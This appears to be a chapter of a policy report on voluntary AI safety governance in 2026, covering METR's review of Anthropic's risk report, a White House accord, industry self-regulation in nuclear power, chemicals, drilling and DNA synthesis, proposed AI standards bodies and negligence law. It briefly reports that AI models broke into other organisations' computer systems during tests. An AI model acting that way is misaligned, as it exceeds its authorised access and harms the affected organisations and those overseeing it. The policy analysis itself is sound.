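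Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing for its stock market flotation that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Outside pressure may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic's research was also moving quickly in the meantime, so the evidence is inconclusive. The choice of document may also have mattered, because a company that misleads investors in such a filing can face lawsuits and penalties, while the legal constraints on Anthropic's risk report were much weaker.

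The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster, which is a reasonable safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

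These terms were better than those of a review that METR staff had published two weeks earlier. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. Readers can have some confidence in the review because the reviewers explained its terms, but even an unused veto can make a reviewer more cautious.

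Anthropic could have gone further. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the company's directors, can request an external review of the risk report, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it had not done so for the August edition. Even so, the discrepancy over the factor of 2 became known only because Anthropic showed its private report to an outsider. A developer that shared nothing would have avoided this embarrassment, so a system that relies on voluntary disclosure gives developers a reason to share less.

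### The White House accord of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The federal government's first response was a voluntary framework for frontier models, which emerged from a White House meeting in August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that officials did not publish it. Without the text, outsiders can't hold companies to the commitments in it.

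The accord of 29 September was at least public. President Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. It is called both the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", the second because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

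Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four steps:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that its models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
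2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and originally had no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), "almost like a constitution". He said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

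Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other executives agreed on the text. The companies largely wrote it, and administration officials helped shape the wording. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg developed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, then circulated a draft, while Huang gathered support among the guests.

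Zuckerberg defended the accord as "a start" and something "the whole industry could come to". The text leaves open turning the four steps into laws or regulations later. Rugaber and colleagues quote Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, who thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. There is also some evidence that companies will hold back without a law requiring it. The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

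The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one important respect, by providing for someone outside the company to check its controls. Wang and colleagues had criticised the 2023 commitments because nobody had created a mechanism to monitor them, and recommended that future ones be precise, suited to the companies that sign them and open to public verification. The accord is aimed mainly at companies that train frontier models, so it avoids asking a software firm to guard weights it doesn't have. It does much less for public verification, since the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

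Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to relying so heavily on self-policing because the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only robust liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

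Some of the steps also repeat what the companies were already doing or had already promised, which makes them easy to keep but means they add little protection. On the same day, Trump weakened the threat of legislation by saying he would never stifle the technology and would not support calls for guardrails. Duball describes the pact as a stopgap for federal legislation that the president continues to oppose.

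Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a test of accountability with three conditions: someone can observe a company's conduct, a competent body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. Under the accord, the auditor can observe and the board committee can demand explanations, but consequences depend on the board. This arrangement is weak where the chief executive controls the board, as at Meta, where Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and considers developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in institutional design, though this is one analyst's judgement and the comparison predates the accord.

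### The first deadlines

The accord got a timetable on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* carries the White House statement, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| What each company should have by then | Deadline |
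|---|---|
| Its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the accord easier to check. By New Year's Day, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. Most of the 2023 promises could not be checked with such a simple question.

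Under the timetable, the companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls, so an auditor may start work without knowing which standards to check against. There is no deadline for completing an audit, and the companies have committed only to "aim" to hold the board meeting. The commitments remain voluntary, and the White House has announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

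There is little evidence of compliance yet because the deadlines are so recent. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to the third step, because an outside evaluator examined private evidence and published a conclusion the company had reason to dislike. But METR assessed particular risks and sections of a report, whereas the accord calls for assessing whether a company's controls work. Anthropic had also begun sharing private material with METR months before the accord existed, so this is evidence that one company was willing to accept outside scrutiny, but not that the accord changed anyone's behaviour.

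## Industry self-regulation in nuclear power, chemicals, offshore drilling and DNA synthesis

Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor and answers to its own board. American nuclear operators accepted much closer supervision from one another after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects and grades its members' plants. INPO is probably the best-known success of industry self-regulation. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation for lessons that AI companies could use. Chemical manufacturers, offshore drillers and sellers of synthetic DNA have also tried to regulate themselves, with weaker tools and more doubtful results.

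### The nuclear institute

The operators founded INPO largely because one company's accident had put every reactor in the country under suspicion, and they feared that a second might end the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* likewise attributes the members' commitment to their recognition that any one utility's actions affect them all. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known history of the institute, describes the same predicament.

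About every two years, a team of roughly twenty people spends a couple of weeks at each plant. Some work for the institute, and others are engineers and managers on loan from other companies, who run similar equipment and know where people cut corners. They watch the operators at work and compare what they see with performance objectives that the members helped to write. The institute then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and gives the result to the company's chief executive in confidence.

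At an annual meeting, the institute's president shows the chief executives every plant's grade, by name. An executive with a poor grade has to face peers whose own businesses are at risk from that plant. This reputational pressure is much more concentrated than pressure from the public, because the audience is small, well informed and has a lot to lose.

The grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes the institute's practices as a key reference for insurers deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what premium. An article from Northwood University reports that a consistently poor grade raises the premium, and that no insurer will cover a plant graded 5. Since a plant can't legally operate without insurance, the lowest grade would force it to close. Reddy points out in a newsletter on AI liability that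 federal law gives operators another reason to watch each other, since all of them must contribute to compensation after a major accident.

The NRC backs up this system with its power to fine an operator or shut a reactor down. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the institute depends on that power. For several years the institute's inspectors had told the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, that the plant was badly run, and little changed. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticisms to the company's board of directors, and the company's two top executives left early the next year. The company responded to the institute's warnings only once the closed plant was losing money every day.

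The NRC and the institute also divide the work. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that the institute's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said the NRC has in effect delegated some of its authority over training programmes to the institute.

The institute keeps its reports confidential because plant staff speak more freely to inspectors when the findings won't be published. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that the NRC could withhold from the public reports that the institute had given it voluntarily. People living near a reactor therefore can't see its grade and have to trust the chief executives, the insurers and the NRC to act on it.

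### How much credit the institute deserves

American reactors improved greatly after 1979. Their capacity factor, the share of their maximum possible output that they produce, rose from about 60% to above 90%. A typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, but by 2010 most plants went through a year without one. The number of these shutdowns is a reasonable measure of how smoothly a plant runs. Jeff Place, an executive at the institute, says recovering from even a very simple one costs roughly $10 million. Much of the time, therefore, what made a plant safer also made it more profitable, so the institute's advice was easier to take.

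It is hard to say how much of this the institute caused. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, so there are no non-members to compare. Camacho cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1998 that modelled the institute's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But a model has to assume what would have happened without the institute, and many other things changed over the same years:

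- The NRC rewrote its rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning after Three Mile Island.
- Several of the worst-performing reactors closed for good, which raised the average.
- From the late 1990s, many states let reactor owners sell power at market prices, so that an idle reactor cost its owner more. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, associated this change and the mergers that came with it with a rise of about 10% in reactors' operating performance.

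None of these measures directly tracks the chance of a meltdown either. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The plant had been producing power reliably, and neither the institute nor the NRC had caught the damage in time. Five years later, a guard's video showed security staff asleep at Peach Bottom.

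Devanney, who writes about the economics of nuclear power, criticizes the institute from the other side, arguing that it is a monopoly controlled by the big utilities, which have little wish to welcome new competitors. Devanney also calls it obsessed with paperwork and notes that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. An industry body may well ask for too much caution if an accident hurts all its members but they don't bear the losses from plants that are never built.

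That complaint is more pressing now that start-ups want to build small reactors. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined the institute's supplier programme. Of the others, Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026, while Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully. The institute had also signed confidentiality agreements or begun talks with a dozen firms outside the pilot programme. But newcomers have not experienced an accident, and they have little to gain yet from advice on running a reactor.

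The NRC is planning to reduce inspections at power plants, and Nieh has justified the plans partly by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture. This may be the effect that Fleckinger and Glachant modelled, in which voluntary effort leads the regulator to push less. Fewer inspections would remove some of the pressure that made the institute's warnings effective.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

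The chemical industry's counterpart to Three Mile Island was the Bhopal disaster of December 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. In 1988 the main US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. Companies had to commit to guiding principles and to codes of practice covering areas such as pollution, process safety and emergency response.

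The programme had no way to find out which members were ignoring it. Members reported on their own progress, and no outsider had to check their reports. The association expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

Unlike the nuclear institute, Responsible Care had many comparable non-members, and American factories must report their toxic releases to the government. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used those reports for 1987 to 1996 to compare each company's pollution with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that companies could use the programme's good reputation to hide poor performance, and that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without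 explicit sanctions.

Dirtier companies might have been slower to improve whether they joined or not. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this self-selection statistically, using factors that influence joining but shouldn't affect pollution directly. From data on 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of the average decline.

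The same two researchers found almost the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they followed 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2010 and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. That implies only a little over 4 accidents per 100 plants each year without membership, so the estimate rests on fairly few events. If the estimate is right, it matters a good deal for catastrophic risk. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, the programme mainly helped companies do what was already in their interest.

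In the mid-2000s the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. The accident study includes years after that change, but its main estimate combines them with the earlier years, so it can't show whether certification made the difference. The pollution study ends too early to show this either.

*Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade association programmes, and its findings give some support to King and Lenox's view of sanctions. Responsible Care attracted the more polluting companies in its industry, while the forest products industry's programme, which had expelled members for breaking its rules, attracted the cleaner ones. The threat of expulsion may therefore discourage companies that only want the label from joining.

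### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers and started the worst offshore oil spill in American history. President Obama's commission on the disaster looked to the nuclear industry as a model. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* records that James Ellis, president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and Zack Pate, its chairman emeritus, gave evidence. The commission then recommended that the oil industry create its own safety institute.

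The commission meant such an institute to work alongside a government regulator. Bill Reilly, the commission's co-chair, wanted one "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). In *BP Deepwater Horizon*, a summary written for the British rail industry, Morse identifies the key part of the recommendation as the idea that self-policing should supplement government regulation.

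The commission also did not want the American Petroleum Institute (API) to be in charge. The API wrote most of the industry's technical standards and was its main lobbyist in Washington. The commission called it a "reliable standard-setter" but found that its lobbying compromised that role, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The API replied that such criticism did a disservice to the thousands of workers committed to safety, and pointed to steps the industry had taken since the explosion.

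The commission gave an example of the conflict. In 1991 the federal offshore regulator was considering action on companies' safety management, and the API asked it to wait while the industry developed its own standard. The regulator agreed and took part in the work. Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report* recounts the commission's finding that the resulting document, published in 1993, left out a key element of process safety and didn't cover drilling rigs. The government did not make a safety management system compulsory until after Deepwater Horizon, almost two decades after the API's request. Whatever the API intended, this was the kind of delay that Glachant warned about.

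The industry responded to the recommendation through the API, which founded the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 and still houses it. The Center publishes guidance, collects information on incidents from its members and accredits the outside firms that audit drilling companies' safety systems. This work is useful, but the Center publishes pooled figures rather than grading each company in front of its peers. Federal rules require the audits, so the main compulsion comes from the government. The government also tightened its own rules at the same time, which makes it hard to credit the Center with any fall in accidents.

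Competition probably explains part of the difference between offshore drilling and nuclear power. In 1979 an American electricity company had a regional monopoly, so it lost nothing by showing a neighbouring utility how it ran its reactor. Oil companies bid against each other for drilling rights and treat much of their technology as a trade secret. *Safety is not proprietary*, the chapter on the industry's culture by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, calls for "a fundamental transformation".

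### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening DNA orders may have the highest stakes of all these voluntary programmes. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers, and a supplier that did not screen orders could sell someone part of a dangerous virus. In 2009 several of the largest suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agree to compare every order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and to check who the customer is.

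The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes. That would be an excellent result for most industry codes, but a few careless suppliers are enough for an attacker, as with the AI developers described earlier. Screening also costs money because experts have to review suspicious orders by hand, so a supplier outside the consortium can be cheaper and faster for honest customers too.

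Consortium membership doesn't guarantee that screening works. In an experiment that American law enforcement knew about in advance, MIT researchers placed disguised orders for harmless pieces of a dangerous pathogen's genome. Nearly all of the several dozen suppliers filled them, including consortium members. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening software often missed harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. The developers updated the software before publication, and it then caught most of these proteins. In both cases outsiders discovered the weakness by testing the system, and the consortium's rules did not require regular testing.

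Binding rules on DNA synthesis screening were still mostly proposals at the start of 2026. The US government first issued voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2010. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that would require federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen. President Trump ordered a revised version within 90 days in May 2025, but the deadline passed without one. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve. A US Senate bill introduced early in 2026 would also require screening.

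Suppliers have often welcomed regulation, since a rule that covered everyone would stop less careful rivals from undercutting them. Careful companies in a voluntary scheme may be useful allies for anyone who wants a law.

### What reviews of voluntary programmes found

Broad reviews give little reason to think Responsible Care was an exception. *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Darnall and Sides, 2008) combined the results of earlier studies with data on more than 30,000 companies. Non-participants improved their environmental performance by 7.7% more than participants. The gap was wider in programmes where members monitored themselves, which is consistent with King and Lenox's findings.

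Morgenstern and Pizer (2007) are a little more positive in *Reality Check*, which brings together case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan. Where they could estimate an effect, it was typically an improvement of around 5% over what would have happened anyway. Both reviews could be right, since one compares participants with non-participants and the other tries to estimate each programme's own effect. In neither review does joining a programme appear to change a company dramatically.

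These averages come mainly from energy use and pollution, which companies produce every day and can reduce a little at a time. They are weaker evidence about rare disasters, and the accident results from Responsible Care show that effects on accidents can differ from effects on routine pollution. A 5% improvement would be worth having for carbon emissions, but if a model could help someone start a pandemic, reducing that danger by 5% would leave almost all of it in place.

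### Conditions for effective self-regulation

The table compares the programmes on five features that seem to have mattered.

| Programme | Shared reputation | Few members | Inspection | Sanctions | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear institute | Very strong | Yes, 27 when the NRC reported | Institute staff and peers, about every two years | Grades shown to other chief executives; higher premiums | Can close a plant |
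| Responsible Care, first years | Strong after Bhopal | No, more than 100 | None from outside | No expulsions | Regulates pollution but didn't enforce the codes |
| Responsible Care, since the mid-2000s | Moderate | No | Outside certifiers | Possible loss of membership | As before |
| Center for Offshore Safety | Moderate | Fairly few | Outside auditors | Few of its own | Requires audits; can stop drilling |
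| DNA screening | Moderate | Few, but many suppliers stay outside | No routine outside tests | Loss of membership | Mainly guidance and funding conditions |

Only the nuclear institute has all five features, and it has the best record. Four industries are too few to tell which feature matters most, especially since the features tend to occur together. But Peach Bottom suggests that even frequent inspection by well-informed peers may fail without a regulator that can shut down operations. The early years of Responsible Care suggest that shared reputation achieves little when members can't see what the others are doing.

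### Proposals for an AI equivalent

Most of the recent American proposals for AI take their structure from finance rather than nuclear power. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. Unlike the nuclear institute, it has compulsory membership, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) says he proposed an AI version in April 2026 and that Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June.

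On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a standards body on the same model. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*), a story Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The administration circulated a draft executive order, which then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Li Jia, writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Meta's Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Huang had opposed it, and that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

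In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decided to go ahead with a standards body without the government. OpenAI confirmed the work on the 15th, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. But no one has set out what it could do to a company that ignored it, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

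The Standards Authority's founders copied FINRA's private structure but not the federal law that makes FINRA membership compulsory. Because of that law, a stockbroker that FINRA expels can't simply carry on trading with the public, whereas an AI company could leave the Standards Authority, or never join, and go on releasing models.

Of the five conditions, shared reputation is probably the most promising for the new body. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 alarmed people about the whole industry, and the three companies' sudden interest in common standards closely resembles that of the nuclear operators in 1979. Unlike the nuclear operators, AI developers compete fiercely, as oil companies do. A Google engineer inspecting OpenAI's training runs would learn what Google most wants to know, so the nuclear institute's use of borrowed staff would be very hard to copy.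 Thomas would rely on full-time inspectors who answer to the new body's board, and let company employees help only with drafting rules. His benchmark for the cost of a good AI engineer is about $1 million a year. The industry can afford that, but using full-time inspectors gives up much of what made peer inspection effective. Companies that coordinate on safety might also need an exemption from antitrust law, which only a statute or a special presidential power could give them.

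Another advantage is that few companies train the most capable models. Thomas would begin with every developer of a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market pass. The Standards Authority's coverage would be narrower. According to Li Jia, the working group doesn't expect its first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, though its standards might cover them later. By contrast, every nuclear operator joined the institute, and none could run a reactor without a licence. Leaving out open models would create the same gap as in DNA screening. At the other extreme, SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes a voluntary group with its own guidelines and more than 120 members, too many for any one member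 to watch all the others closely.

The companies haven't decided whether the Standards Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but Li Jia reports that some of those involved doubt it has the resources to do all the testing needed. If the Standards Authority only writes standards and certifies auditors, it will be more like the Center for Offshore Safety than the nuclear institute. It could also have the same conflict of interest as the API, because its three founders all lobby on federal AI law. Some people in the industry also worry that it will raise barriers for smaller competitors, much as Devanney says the nuclear institute does.

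To limit industry control, Thomas proposes a board on which independent members outnumber industry members by two or three, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public members and 10 from industry. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, so neither could pack the board alone. Developers would elect the industry members instead of having one seat each, which would make it harder for a single company to push through rules that mainly hurt its rivals. This design is much stronger than the API's arrangement, but independent members would still depend on staff, and often on companies, to understand the technology.

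The two plans differ most on sanctions. Under Thomas's proposal, a developer that broke the rules might have to do extra testing or accept stricter monitoring. A government supervisor could impose large fines or suspend a model, and the developer could appeal to the board, then the supervisor and finally a federal court. Thomas also suggests licensing the safety officers who sign off on tests inside each company. The risk of losing a licence would give them a personal reason to refuse to approve a false result, which neither the accord nor the Standards Authority has so far done.

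The supervisor would also press the self-regulator to keep writing rules. Thomas argues that without pressure, a self-regulator will write only enough rules to satisfy the law. He would let the supervisor demand a rule on a particular subject by a fixed date, and write its own if the response was inadequate. The API's 1993 document would have been a good occasion to use this power. The Standards Authority has no such supervisor, and the three companies wanted one before the executive order stalled.

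The US government can, in a sense, stop AI releases. Thomas recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable Fable 5 after its release, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI and lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the administration was regularly blocking releases "based on unspecified criteria" (ARI 2026). The NRC, by contrast, could close Peach Bottom for breaking rules that its operator knew. A company that can't tell what will trigger intervention has less reason to invest in meeting a standard, because doing so may not protect it.

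Supporters of standards disagree about how much to trust this government with them. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setters and auditors to a regulator that the White House would control. Thomas shares some of this worry because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas sees the private board as the main protection against White House control. ARI would have the federal government set minimum standards for every developer's safety framework. The nuclear record fits ARI's plan or Thomas's better than a purely private body, because the institute always worked alongside a regulator. Gadinis's concern is still a reason to put the regulator's powers and criteria in a statute, where a president can't change them at will.

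Congress may take years to pass such a law. In the meantime, Thomas suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, with protection from antitrust suits, and federal agencies could buy AI only from companies that meet the resulting standards. The government could then withhold business from companies that fall short, as it tried to do with DNA suppliers. A more immediate problem is that the White House timetable calls for companies to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, possibly before the body that is supposed to certify those auditors exists.

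## How courts can turn voluntary standards into legal duties

Neither the White House accord nor the planned Standards Authority has a stated penalty for a company that falls short. But if an AI model injures someone, the victim can show a court what the developer promised and what its industry recommended. The court can then make the developer pay damages for falling short, even though no legislature adopted the standard.

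### How a standard becomes evidence

A victim who sues for negligence in the United States has to prove duty, breach (a failure to take reasonable care), causation and damage. In the earlier example, the victim is the hospital whose network a criminal shut down with the help of an AI model.

A duty of care is usually easy to establish in a negligence case. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone whose body or property its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it.

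Voluntary standards matter most when a court decides whether a developer breached its duty of care. Few judges or jurors know how a careful developer tests a model, so each side calls experts, who point to what other developers do and to published guidance. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Breaking a safety statute is even stronger evidence and can settle the question. A practice can count as evidence without being universal. Wildeford argues that it can become a best practice once it is common in the industry and experts generally approve of it.

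To prove causation, the hospital has to show that the missing safeguard would probably have stopped the attack. The developer will also argue that the criminal caused the damage. Most courts now accept that argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable. A developer whose published safety framework lists ways criminals might use its model will struggle to call one of them unforeseeable. Some courts may reject such suits anyway. Courts have sometimes shielded gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because judges thought the lawsuits would be bad for society or hard to manage.

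Negligence requires damage, which is its main limit as a way of enforcing promises. A developer that breaks all its commitments but harms nobody is not liable in negligence.

### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and went down with a cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been away for twenty-one hours. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept the barge afloat if anyone had been aboard to notice the leak. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, made the barge's owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking. In his formula, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution when

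*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose a developer wants to test whether a new model can write a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. Isolating the test machines from the internet would cost $5 million. Without isolation, there is a 2% chance that a worm escapes and does $400 million of damage. *P* × *L* is $8 million, which is more than isolation would cost, so a developer that skips it is negligent.

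Now suppose isolation would only halve the chance of an escape. Economists usually compare a precaution's cost with the risk it removes, which here is $4 million, so they would excuse the developer. Someone who applied Hand's formula to the original figures would still find the developer negligent. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that the test Hand used differs somewhat from the one modern economists use in his name.

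The formula is least helpful for catastrophes, because nobody can currently estimate their probability precisely enough. Suppose the worm could do $100 billion of damage. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $10 million and the developer should pay for isolation. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is only $1 million and the developer need not pay. Nobody can currently tell those two probabilities apart. Courts can lean towards caution, as the Privy Council in London did in 1966 after spilled oil caught fire in Sydney harbour, when it held that a reasonable person guards against even a very small risk if the possible harm is great enough. But a developer can't work out a testing budget from that principle. A jury that can't estimate *P* can still compare what a developer did with a written list of precautions, so an industry standard may carry more weight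 than the formula in a catastrophic case.

### Common practice is not a ceiling

A developer in such a case might reply that none of its competitors isolate their test machines either. Tug owners tried this argument after two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. With radio receivers, the crews could have heard a weather warning in time to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, but most tug owners didn't supply radios.

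In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) still held the tugs' owner partly responsible. He accepted that reasonable care is usually common practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

This ruling is directly relevant to the clauses, such as OpenAI's, that let AI companies weaken their safeguards when competitors do. In court, the competitor's conduct would be evidence that the weaker safeguards were normal, but a jury could still find that both companies were careless.

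Custom sometimes has more influence. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand left open whether a barge owner must keep someone aboard at night, and suggested that the custom of the harbour might settle it. Many American courts also let doctors' customary practice define reasonable care in malpractice suits. AI developers would struggle to claim the same deference, because their practices are only a few years old and keep changing.

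### The legal weight of the NIST framework

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States. The paper's main example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, whose 2024 supplement on generative AI suggests that developers "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system whose risks are unacceptable.

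Kierans and colleagues rely on the *Hooper* ruling. If courts ask what is reasonable and not just what is common, a developer can't excuse itself by showing that few others have a plan to halt. A court would probably find NIST's suggestions reasonable, because NIST consulted widely and has a reputation for being even-handed. The companies have also warned of catastrophic risks themselves, and the 2023 White House commitments named the NIST framework as a place to develop shared standards. Kierans and colleagues conclude that many developers appear to be breaching a duty of care already, and that a company without a plan to halt would be liable for any damage that resulted from not having one.

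A victim's lawyer can put the NIST framework before a jury, and a developer that ignored it will have to explain why. But Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that such standards are "not automatically binding", and the claim that developers are already in breach is much harder to defend.

One difficulty is that the framework mostly describes process. NIST tells organisations to apply it "as best suits their needs", so a company can follow it by planning to halt only at an extremely high level of danger. Causation is also hard to prove. If a worm escapes from a badly isolated test machine, the victim has to show that a plan to halt would have prevented the escape, which is true only if the developer would have judged the test unacceptable beforehand. The lack of isolation is far better evidence, so technical standards that say how to isolate a machine or secure model weights would help victims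 more than another management framework.

Developers' published safety frameworks now generally describe when a company would hold back a model, so a vague plan is probably a more common failing than a missing one.

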